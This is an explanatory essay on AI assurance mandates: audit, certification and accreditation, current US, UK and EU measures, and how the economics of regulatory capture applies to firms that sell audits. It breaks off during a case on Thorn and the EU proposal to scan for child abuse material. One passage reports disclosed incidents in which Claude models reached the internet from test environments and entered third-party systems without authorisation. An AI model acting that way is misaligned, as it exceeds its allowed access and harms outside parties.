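# Safety vendors as lobbyists and the risk of capture in AI assurance mandates

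## AI assurance mandates and the firms that sell assurance

AI assurance is an outside check of an AI system or its developer that produces a report, rating or certificate for other people to rely on. In December 2026 six large AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) pledged to the White House that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

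The pledge adds dates to an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirement, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the pledge's deadline by signing a contract with a firm that reads its policies, or with one that spends months attacking its models. Whether the audit is useful to people outside these companies depends on what the auditor may examine, who chose and pays the auditor, what follows a bad finding, and whether the tests detect real danger.

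An assurance mandate is a legal or official requirement to buy assurance or a safety product. Mandates create customers for the firms that sell these, so those firms have an interest in how legislators write the rules. That interest is a reason to read a mandate closely, but it does not prove that the mandate is bad, since someone has to do the checking and will expect to be paid.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

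People use these four words loosely, so an example may help. Larkspur, an invented developer, sells access to a large language model. It has promised the public that the model will refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, and that only forty named employees can copy its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a 48-author plan for private auditing of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, an outside team puts 500 dangerous questions to Larkspur's model and reports that it gave useful help on eleven. The paper reserves "verification" for checking one specific claim, such as the forty names.

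An audit is broader. The auditor examines Larkspur's records, technology and claims, then gives an opinion on whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets a standard. For the weights, the auditor might pull a year of access logs, compare them with the list of forty and interview the people who grant access. For the weapons promise, the auditor might rerun part of the evaluation and ask why the eleven failures got through. Most of this requires non-public information, which Brundage and colleagues include in their definition of an audit for frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. Audits also vary in rigor, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best existing practice at the start of 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor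 could rule out serious deception by the company. They did not think the top two levels were feasible yet.

In certification, a certifier declares that something meets a written standard. Larkspur might seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run its AI work. A certifier who finds these in order can issue the certificate without asking the model any dangerous questions, so Larkspur could hold it in the same month that the model fails on eleven such questions.

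Accreditation bodies assess the firms that provide assurance. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that accreditation confirms that an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. In 2025 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would inspect those firms, but not the companies they certify.

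The differences affect what counts as meeting the December pledge. The White House statement uses the word "auditor", but according to Mascellino, the accord behind it calls for an external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's controls work. A company that commissioned only the 500 questions could therefore argue that it had complied.

### What is law in December 2026

Few of the measures in the news require AI developers to buy anything. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff offered input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. Only Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo audits. California and Virginia are working on who may call themselves an auditor and by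 what standards.

None of the US federal bills has become law. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, in the same week as an earlier bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Britain has a respected public tester, the AI Security Institute, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel companies to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

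| Status | Measure | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year |
| Law | California SB 813 | A state agency convenes groups to set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government approves to assess AI systems |
| Law | California AB 1405 | AI auditors must join a state registry before they offer or conduct audits |
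| Law | Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies the licensing of IVOs |
| Law | New York City's bias audit law | Employers need an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools |
| Law | EU AI Act | Some high-risk systems need an outside conformity assessment |
| Voluntary | White House accord | Six companies hire external auditors |
| Voluntary | UK AI Security Institute testing | Developers may give a government body early access to models |
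| Voluntary | ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies may seek a certificate for their AI management |
| Proposed | FRONTIER Act | Congress would create federal oversight of frontier AI |
| Proposed | OpenAI's blueprint | A developer's own design for federal rules |

### The case for making developers buy assurance

The argument begins with the fact that Larkspur knows how often its model fails and which results it left out of the launch announcement, while its customers and insurers know only what Larkspur tells them. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some of the detail would help attackers and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret.

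Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and it can drive the better product out of the market. Suppose Larkspur spends heavily on safety while a rival spends little and makes the same claims. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they will not pay Larkspur extra, and Larkspur must either cut its safety budget or accept lower profits. A believable audit would let buyers see the difference.

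The argument so far supports a market in audits, but not yet a law requiring them. If buyers value proof, Larkspur will pay for an audit without being compelled to, just as manufacturers have long paid Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing organisation, to certify their goods.

The stronger reason for a mandate is harm to third parties. Suppose a criminal uses Larkspur's model to steal a hospital's records. The hospital was not Larkspur's customer, so it had no contract through which to demand an audit. Larkspur and its customers will spend less on preventing the theft than it would cost the hospital, because they do not bear the loss. Something similar has already happened without a criminal's involvement. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third-party systems without authorisation.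 Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

Voluntary checking also tends to miss the companies that most need it. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so a developer with something to hide can decline. Even efficient audits cost money, and if only some companies buy them, those companies bear an expense that the others avoid. Brundage and colleagues argue that wide participation matters for this reason, though they would achieve it partly through insurance and government purchasing. A rule that binds every frontier developer removes the disadvantage of volunteering.

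Before several AI releases, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that skilled outsiders with access notice faults the developer missed. It is weaker evidence for compulsory private audits, because the testers were public bodies with no clients to retain and the developers had volunteered.

Why private firms should do the work is a separate question. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public supervision, because they think governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and they would rather not concentrate oversight in a single institution. The 48 authors include people at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, at UL Solutions, which certifies products, and at the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. The paper states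 that authorship implies no endorsement by anyone's employer, and many of the authors work at universities or policy institutes. Still, organisations of this kind would gain from compulsory private auditing. The argument from third-party harm holds regardless of who makes it, but the preference for private auditors over public ones is much more closely aligned with the vendors' interest and needs more support than a general observation about government hiring.

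### Who sells assurance, and how much of it

A safety vendor is any organisation, commercial or non-profit, that earns income from audits, tests, certificates or safety tools. Six types matter here.

- Accounting firms already sell opinions on company accounts. The Transparency Coalition holds them up as the model for AI auditing, since firms such as Deloitte stake their reputation on each signature.
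- Cybersecurity assessors attack a client's systems with permission and report the holes, a service called penetration testing.
- Algorithm auditors test a particular system for bias or accuracy. BSI, the British Standards Institution, sells one such service covering algorithms, models and datasets.
- Model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research measure what advanced models can do and how they tend to behave.
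- Insurers that certify write a standard and can offer better terms to companies that pass an audit against it.
- Makers of filters and detectors sell software. A filter blocks dangerous requests or answers; a detector flags things such as machine-made images or an attack in progress.

Non-profits belong in this company. An evaluator without shareholders still has salaries to pay, and a mandate can pay them.

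The fullest official count of AI assurance firms is British and now two years old. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK: 84 specialists, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters. They employed about 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it), of which the specialists accounted for £0.36 billion. The count leaves out non-profits and universities, including some that test the most advanced models, and it includes AI developers, which are not independent assessors of AI.

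DSIT's 2024 report forecast that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at the pace of the previous five years. Ten months later, the DSIT roadmap raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to AI adoption fall, but repeated the figure of 524 firms. Ministers present assurance as a growth industry as well as a safeguard, which gives the government its own motive for encouraging demand.

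DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) gives more recent figures for a related trade, the protection of AI systems against attack. It counts 111 UK providers of AI security, up from 66 in a study the year before. It also surveyed 50 AI security firms on what would help or encourage them to expand their services, and 70% cited client demand and 51% legislation. The sample is small and the survey did not ask about lobbying, so it is evidence only of an interest in new rules. Demand does seem to follow law. The 2024 report cites a study by British regulators in which more buyers of assurance were looking to the EU AI Act and the New York bias audit law when buying it.

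It is harder to establish what the buyers get. The DSIT roadmap called the quality of the goods and services on sale "currently unclear" and found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, now chairs a consortium to professionalise the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. The information asymmetry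 that justifies auditing Larkspur therefore also applies to its auditor, because a customer who cannot judge the model will usually be unable to judge the audit.

### Compliance theatre, rent and capture

In an ordinary market, a seller of poor audits would eventually lose customers. A mandate weakens this pressure because customers have to buy an audit from someone and may want only the signature. The result can be compliance theatre, meaning checks that satisfy a rule and reassure outsiders without lowering the risk. For example, an auditor might confirm that Larkspur has a written policy on biological weapons but never test whether the model follows it.

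A mandate can also create rent, which is income above what a seller needs to stay in business. Suppose $400,000 would cover a competent firm's costs for auditing Larkspur, including a normal profit. If the law lets only three firms sign the report and they charge $1 million, the extra $600,000 is rent. If any competent firm may sign, competition pushes the fee back towards $400,000, and auditors get a lot of new work but little rent. A growing market by itself is therefore poor evidence that sellers have rigged a rule.

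Regulatory capture means rules or enforcement that serve an organised private interest at the public's expense. People who use the term usually mean capture by the regulated firms. AI developers may press for a cheap, undemanding audit, or the larger ones may want an exclusionary rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Once the law is in force, developers can also win over auditors, even without paying them. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worried that auditors who go to the Friday drinks would become friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them.

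Firms that sell compliance services gain from a rule when it requires many companies to buy and makes them buy again each year or with each new model. They gain further when the rule limits who may sell. There are respectable arguments for each of these features. Wide coverage reaches careless developers, models can change enough within weeks to make an audit stale, and registration may keep out incompetent providers. Finding one of these features in a law is therefore not enough to tell whether vendors have captured it.

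Developers and vendors often disagree, most obviously over the fee, and legislators can learn from their disputes. But they can also find terms that suit both. A large developer and an established auditor may each welcome an elaborate annual audit at $1 million, because the developer can afford it and its smaller rivals cannot. Or they may agree on a light audit at a comfortable price, which saves them both work but leaves the hospital's records no safer.

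## Working out who gains from a mandate

A bargain between developers and auditors can become law only if the people who would pay for it fail to stop it. Economists have studied contests of this kind since the 1960s, and their work supplies a procedure that a reader can apply to a bill before it passes:

1. List the groups that the mandate would affect.
2. Estimate what each member of each group would gain or lose in a year.
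3. Ask how hard it would be for the group to organise.
4. Write down the argument that the group could make in public.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a law makes ten frontier developers, including Larkspur, buy an audit every year. Each audit costs a competent firm $2 million, including a normal profit. The government has approved five auditors, and they charge $3 million per audit. The total rent is 10 × ($3 million − $2 million) = $10 million a year, or $2 million for each auditor if they share the work equally.

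### Who can organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption among social scientists that people with a shared interest would act on it. He pointed out that a favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member would rather let the others pay for the campaign. In a large group no single contribution changes the result, so self-interested members give nothing, even when they all agree on the goal.

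Small groups can avoid this problem. In *collective action*, a later dictionary entry, Olson (2008) explains that each member gets a tenth of the benefit of acting in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. In the invented mandate, one auditor would gain $2 million a year. If a $500,000 campaign would raise the chance of the law passing by 30 percentage points, the auditor's expected gain in the first year is $600,000, so it should pay for the campaign even if its four rivals contribute nothing. Because the rivals get the same benefit free, Olson expected small groups to lobby less than would be best for them jointly, and their largest members to pay more than their share of the cost.

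The ten developers are a small group too. Each faces a bill of $3 million, so they have as much reason to organise as the auditors and more money at stake.

Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders cannot have. Olson's main example was the American Medical Association. Doctors joined for its journals, conferences and help in malpractice suits, and their dues also paid for its lobbying, which Olson called a by-product. Accountants already join professional institutes for training and standing, and an institute can likewise use their dues to campaign for AI audit work, while a new association of algorithm auditors would have to ask its members for a lobbying budget.

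The people a mandate is meant to protect are the hardest to organise. A hospital, for example, does not know in advance that a criminal will use Larkspur's model to steal its records. Safety advocates speak for such victims, usually funded by donors. Olson thought his theory "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic groups, so the first three steps are no guide to whether advocates will get involved or what they will ask for.

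### More customers, higher fees or fewer rivals

Suppose the five auditors want more than $10 million. They could ask for a higher fee, or they could ask the legislature to extend the duty to 2,000 deployers, meaning companies such as banks and hospitals that use AI models in their own services. A deployer's audit is simpler. If it costs $50,000 to perform and sells for $70,000, the rent is 2,000 × $20,000, or $40 million a year. That is four times the rent from the developers, although the margin on each audit is one-fiftieth the size. To collect the same extra $40 million from the ten developers, the auditors would have to raise each fee from $3 million to $7 million.

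The wider duty is also likely to meet weaker resistance. Every developer would notice an extra $4 million and could afford a lobbyist to fight it. A deployer that fought the extension with $1 million would spend about fourteen times its own annual bill, mostly for the benefit of 1,999 other companies.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) offers some evidence that an industry's chance of winning regulation depends on who would pay for it. Stigler argued that politicians supply regulation to industries in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. He expected an occupation that sells to the general public to win licensing more easily than one that sells to a few organised employers. In data for 1960, members of the licensed professions he examined were less often employed by businesses than members of the unlicensed ones. Veterinarians, who sold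 to a well-defined group of livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population. These results are only suggestive. Stigler also tried to explain when each state began to license eleven occupations, but the size of the occupation and its concentration in cities explained at most a third of the variation for any occupation, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

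Deployers can lobby too. Many banks and hospitals already pay dues to trade associations for other reasons, so lobbying can be a by-product for them, as it was for doctors. A duty on small shops or independent clinics would probably meet less opposition than one on banks, even if the same number had to pay.

All of this rent, now $50 million a year from the two duties, depends on there being only five approved auditors. Open competition would remove it, though auditors together would still have $120 million of work a year. If the law instead fixed fees and let newcomers in, the rent would survive but more firms would share it. With 25 auditors, each would get $2 million instead of $10 million. Scope is therefore worth more to sellers than price only while something keeps competitors out.

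Stigler used the same reasoning to explain why industries often prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, since a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. He hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. In American trucking, one of his examples, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,836 in 1955, although trucks were carrying far more freight and thousands of firms had applied for certificates.

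A market can also stay closed for a while without any legal barrier. Qualified people are so scarce that a sudden mandate would push up fees even if the law let anyone compete. Some of the increase would go to those people as higher pay, and it should shrink as more people learn the work, whereas a legal limit on the number of auditors can keep fees high for much longer.

Stigler's list of what industries seek from government also includes action against substitutes and in favour of complements, which are products used together with the industry's own. Butter producers, he wrote, would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. For an AI auditor, the substitutes are the developer's in-house testing and free testing by a government institute. Detailed logs are a complement because they make an audit easier to perform and sell, so auditors gain from a rule that makes developers keep them.

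A rule of this kind can help firms it does not regulate. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which competed with railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Damage to roads could justify a weight limit, but hardly one that depended on how many stations a truck served. A clause that gives developers no credit for their own tests deserves similar scrutiny, though it is easier to defend because developers have obvious reasons to be lenient with themselves.

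### What limits the gain

Sellers rarely get everything they want. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) formalized Stigler's argument and found that the costs of using politics limit how much the winning group can gain. The politician in this kind of model wants support from both the industry and its customers, and that support rises with the industry's profit and falls as customers pay more.

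Raising the audit fee earns the auditors more money only up to a point. Beyond it, they lose more from developers leaving the market than they gain from those that stay. At that point, a small cut in the fee costs the auditors almost nothing, but everyone who pays it notices the saving. A politician who makes the cut therefore wins more support than he loses, so he will give the auditors less than their ideal. In an AI bill, the compromise might be a fee cap, an exemption for small firms or a later start date. A bill with such a concession may still reflect the auditors' influence.

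Gary Becker described another limit in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). When a rule wastes resources, the losers lose more than the winners gain, so they have more reason to fight the rule than the winners have to support it. Wasteful rules should therefore be harder to pass and to keep.

The 2,000 deployers together pay $140 million a year, of which $40 million is rent and $100 million covers the auditors' work. If that work prevented no harm, the deployers would lose $3.50 for every dollar of rent.

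However, Becker's limit does not necessarily push a mandate towards safety. Suppose the auditors replace the $50,000 examination with a $10,000 review of documents and charge $30,000. They still earn $40 million in rent, but the deployers now pay only $60 million and have much less reason to complain. If neither side bears the harm that the fuller audit would have prevented, pressure to reduce waste can lead both to accept audits that are mainly for show.

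### The public argument

Auditors are unlikely to ask a legislature for $40 million in rent. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) explains how a group can get such a benefit while the public discussion is about something else. Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but found that some companies were afraid he would succeed.

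His name for the pattern comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to meet or even approve of each other.

Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would not have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted less competition but as much drinking as possible. His best modern case was the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, as did most environmental groups. Miners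 of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage.

A duty to buy an outside audit resembles the scrubber rule, since it prescribes a method. A performance standard would instead require developers to keep danger below a stated level by whatever means they choose. A safety advocate might accept either rule, but an auditor needs the duty to buy audits. Performance standards are harder to apply to AI at present, because nobody can measure the danger of a model nearly as well as regulators could measure the sulphur leaving a chimney.

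The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has applied Yandle's theory to AI, with large developers as the bootleggers and safety advocates as the Baptists. It warns that costly rules would protect large developers from smaller rivals. It recommends private governance instead, in which competing providers would lose money and credibility if their assurances proved worthless. This would create customers for assurance firms, but the institute does not consider those firms as an interest group. Its argument also relies on customers leaving bad providers, and a developer that wants only a signature has no reason to leave.

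In AI, one organisation can be both bootlegger and Baptist in Yandle's sense, and its moral concern may be sincere. Yandle described how corn growers used Earth Day in 1998 to defend a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, by citing its climate benefits. He called such groups bootleggers in "Baptist costumes", which suggests that the moral argument is a disguise. Suppose, by contrast, that Fieldfare, an invented non-profit, employs people who took pay cuts because they fear that AI could help someone start a pandemic. It earns 60% of its income by testing developers' models, and it asks legislators to make such tests compulsory. Its staff believe their testimony, but the law would also help fund their salaries by increasing demand for the tests.

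Legislators have good reason to invite Fieldfare to help draft the mandate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes, in discussing large technology companies, that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and that those people are seldom disinterested. In Yandle's original story, the Baptists had no reason to defend a clause that served only the bootleggers. At Fieldfare, the people who believe in the mandate also profit from it, so to oppose such a clause they would have to notice it and give up the income. Legislators could test Fieldfare's position by asking whether it would support free testing by a public institute to the same standard. A refusal would be informative, though Fieldfare might sincerely doubt that the institute could do the work as well.

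### Where the groups agree and where they split

The table shows what each group would probably want if it acted only on its own interest. Real organisations may want something different, especially when their members care about more than income.

| Group | Scope | Price | Entry | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist vendors | Many customers and frequent audits | High fees | A test of technical skill | Little liability for dangers they miss |
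| Accounting firms | Many customers, including ordinary businesses | High and predictable fees | A professional licence they already hold | A cap on damages |
| Large developers | A duty that also covers their rivals | Low fees | Many auditors to choose from | A clean audit as a defence in court |
| Safety advocates | The systems they consider most dangerous | Enough to pay for thorough work | Competent auditors without ties to developers | Developers and auditors both answer for harm |

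Vendors, accountants and many advocates would all like more companies to undergo audits, so the mandate's scope offers the broadest basis for a coalition. The coalition could still split over which companies to audit. An advocate who fears catastrophe from the most capable models gains little from 2,000 audits of customer-service chatbots, and may lose if those audits take skilled people away from frontier work.

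Vendors and developers have opposing interests over fees, except where a large developer wants an expensive requirement that its smaller rivals cannot afford. That motive is more plausible when the rule covers small companies. For a company that spends $1 billion training a model, a $3 million audit adds 0.3% to that cost, so it can hardly be what keeps competitors out. But a $70,000 audit could matter a good deal to a start-up with six employees.

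Firms that sell audits have conflicting interests in who may enter the market. Specialists would like the law to require experience of attacking AI models, which most accounting firms lack, while accounting firms would like it to require a professional licence, which most specialists lack. Each side can argue, with some justification, that its requirement protects the public from incompetent auditors.

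Vendors and developers can agree on liability rules that harm someone else. If a clean audit gives Larkspur a defence in court, Larkspur will pay more for one, and auditors will sell more of them. The hospital whose records were stolen would then find it harder to recover its losses. Advocates have reason to object, but the clause creating the defence is technical, and they may have used up their influence getting an audit duty at all.

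### What would show capture

The procedure produces a suspicion, and critics have good reasons to doubt how much it can establish. One reason is that the theory seems to fit any outcome. Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", but he treated burdensome rules as exceptions that the same theory could explain. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses in his article. Yandle remarked that once you know the pattern, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on its author's years in government, calls the pattern universal. If every law has such a coalition behind it, finding one behind an audit law cannot show whether the law is bad.

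The theory is more useful if the reader makes a prediction before seeing the final text. For the invented mandate, it predicts that vendors will work harder to extend the duty to deployers than to raise developers' fees, and that they will resist open entry. The prediction would fail if the vendors campaigned for open entry and for free public testing as an alternative. Stigler's weak results on licensing show that the evidence can go against the theory.

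A second objection is that the procedure infers motives from results. Five auditors may share $10 million in rent because they lobbied for a closed list, or because only five firms were competent when the law took effect. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. An investigator has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

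Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, adapt this approach to AI. They require a policy outcome to be against the public interest and to result from industry influence before they call it capture, so successful lobbying for a policy that serves the public does not count. The first requirement is hard to apply because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI.

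Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

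These interviews are better evidence about developers than about vendors. Wei and colleagues list eight kinds of industry actor, which include cloud companies and venture capital firms but not sellers of assurance. Auditors appear elsewhere in the paper as private regulators whom developers might capture. The interviews also took place two years before Illinois passed its audit law, when vendors had less to gain.

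*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of influence, including private meetings, officials moving to industry jobs and companies setting standards through consortia, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list is a useful guide to what investigators might look for, but Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not measure how much capture there is.

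How often lobbying is found depends heavily on which articles are read and who reads them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that researchers had made on the subject, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Two annotators read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. A private meeting between a vendor and a bill's sponsor is worth following up, but it does not by itself show capture.

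The remaining objection is that a rule can enrich the companies that sell what it requires and still be good. Peltzman came to a less absolute view than Stigler's. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that rules that really benefit health or safety can also restrict competition. American drug approval, for example, imposes costs that established companies can bear more easily than small innovators can.

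Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of capture in such cases. Capture is weak if industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule but the public is still better off than without it. It is strong if the public would do better with no rule, or with a complete replacement. For example, the 2,000 deployers pay $140 million a year, including $40 million in rent. Suppose vendors lobbied successfully for the closed list of auditors, and everyone except the auditors counts as the public.

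If the audits prevent $300 million of harm a year, the public gains $160 million despite the rent, so the capture is weak. If they prevent only $60 million, the public loses $80 million. In that case, opening the market would not make the extension worthwhile, because the work alone costs $100 million.

If the audits prevent $120 million of harm, the public loses $20 million a year under the closed list, and a critic could reasonably call for repeal. If the legislature instead let other competent firms compete and fees fell to cost, the public would pay $100 million for the same audits and gain $20 million.

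## Judging whether vendors shaped a law

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence of what an industry wanted, what it did to get it and how the law changed. Evidence about safety vendors tends to emerge piece by piece, as a product list, a letter or a position paper, and critics are often tempted to treat the first piece as proof of the rest.

### A ladder of evidence

Five kinds of evidence form a rough ladder, from the easiest to find to the hardest:

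1. Financial interest: the vendor would earn more if the law passed.
2. Access: the vendor met or corresponded with the people writing the law.
3. A stated request: the vendor asked for a particular provision.
4. Matching text: the provision appeared after the vendor asked for it, and no other explanation fits as well.
5. A worse outcome: the public would have been better off with a different provision or with none.

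A vendor's financial interest in a law is often obvious without investigation. A company that sells age checks gains from any law that makes websites verify ages, even if nobody at the company has ever spoken to a legislator. Access to legislators shows that the vendor had a chance to influence the law, but legislators also meet people whose advice they ignore. The evidence of influence is stronger if they met the vendor and turned its critics away.

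Matching text is stronger evidence when the wording is unusual. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that vendors shaped a bill's audit clause at one in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. The clause requires an "independent" auditor. If 90% of vendor-shaped clauses and 60% of others use that word, finding it multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the chance to only 27%. Now suppose the clause instead requires auditors to have seven years' experience with one commercial certificate. If 40% of vendor-shaped clauses and only 2% of others contain a requirement that narrow, finding one multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the chance to 83%. These percentages are invented, but a legislator is much less likely to arrive at an unusual requirement without help than a common one.

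A case can have evidence high on the ladder and none lower down. A vendor can publish a request without meeting anyone, and a legislature can write a bad audit law without a vendor's help. A vendor can also improve a law. Fieldfare, the invented non-profit evaluator, might propose banning developers from editing their auditors' reports. If the legislature copied that proposal word for word, the text would match and the public would probably gain.

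### Gray Swan and California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for advanced AI. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it. On 19 July Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly three days earlier. The article alleged a possible conflict of interest, because Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to producing the audit data the bill would require.

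Hendrycks had a financial interest and unusually good access. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he played a big role in drafting the bill. However, the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel told Pirate Wires that the centre had created the arm "partially" because Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, had contacted them. That makes it less likely that the bill began as a search for customers, but Hendrycks still had a conflict of interest.

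Gray Swan (2024) answered within a week that it held no position on SB 1047, would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements, and was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company". Hendrycks would give up his whole stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, but would stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The denial rules out selling audits, but a security company can profit from an audit law in other ways. A developer expecting an audit might buy Gray Swan's tools to find its own faults first, even if Gray Swan designed them for another purpose. Gray Swan would presumably reply that it wanted to sell to AI developers of every size and that its business model did not depend on the bill.

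The divestment is better evidence than the denial because Hendrycks gave something up. Someone who supported the bill mainly to raise the value of his shares would have had little reason to give them up while the bill was still before the legislature. But the stake had begun to embarrass the bill's supporters, and selling it could not undo any advice he had given while he owned it. Investigators could learn more by checking whether he had argued for compulsory audits before the company existed.

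Nothing in these accounts shows Gray Swan requesting a provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so it had no measurable effect on the public. The evidence therefore shows only financial interest and access. It supports a rule that people who help draft bills should disclose their holdings at the start.

Disclosure of holdings would still miss some ties. Goldman reported that in November 2024 Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity. Hendrycks said he had been working with the company on evaluating models. Pay that small gives him no financial motive, but people can also become loyal to colleagues and shared projects.

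### Thorn and the EU proposal on child abuse material

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order online services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Supporters wanted to find abused children and stop images of them from spreading. Opponents called the proposal "chat control" and warned that it would weaken end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

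Thorn, an American non-profit, supported the proposal and sells the kind of software the proposal would require. Its product Safer compares uploaded images with a database of known abuse images and uses AI to flag new ones. According to the European Press Prize's *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance*, a 2023 investigation by several European newsrooms, companies including Vimeo, Flickr and OpenAI used Thorn's tools, and the US Department of Homeland Security had spent $4.3 million on licences since 2018. The EU's transparency register listed Thorn as a charity. In 2022, Thorn paid more than €600,000 to FGS Global, a lobbying firm.

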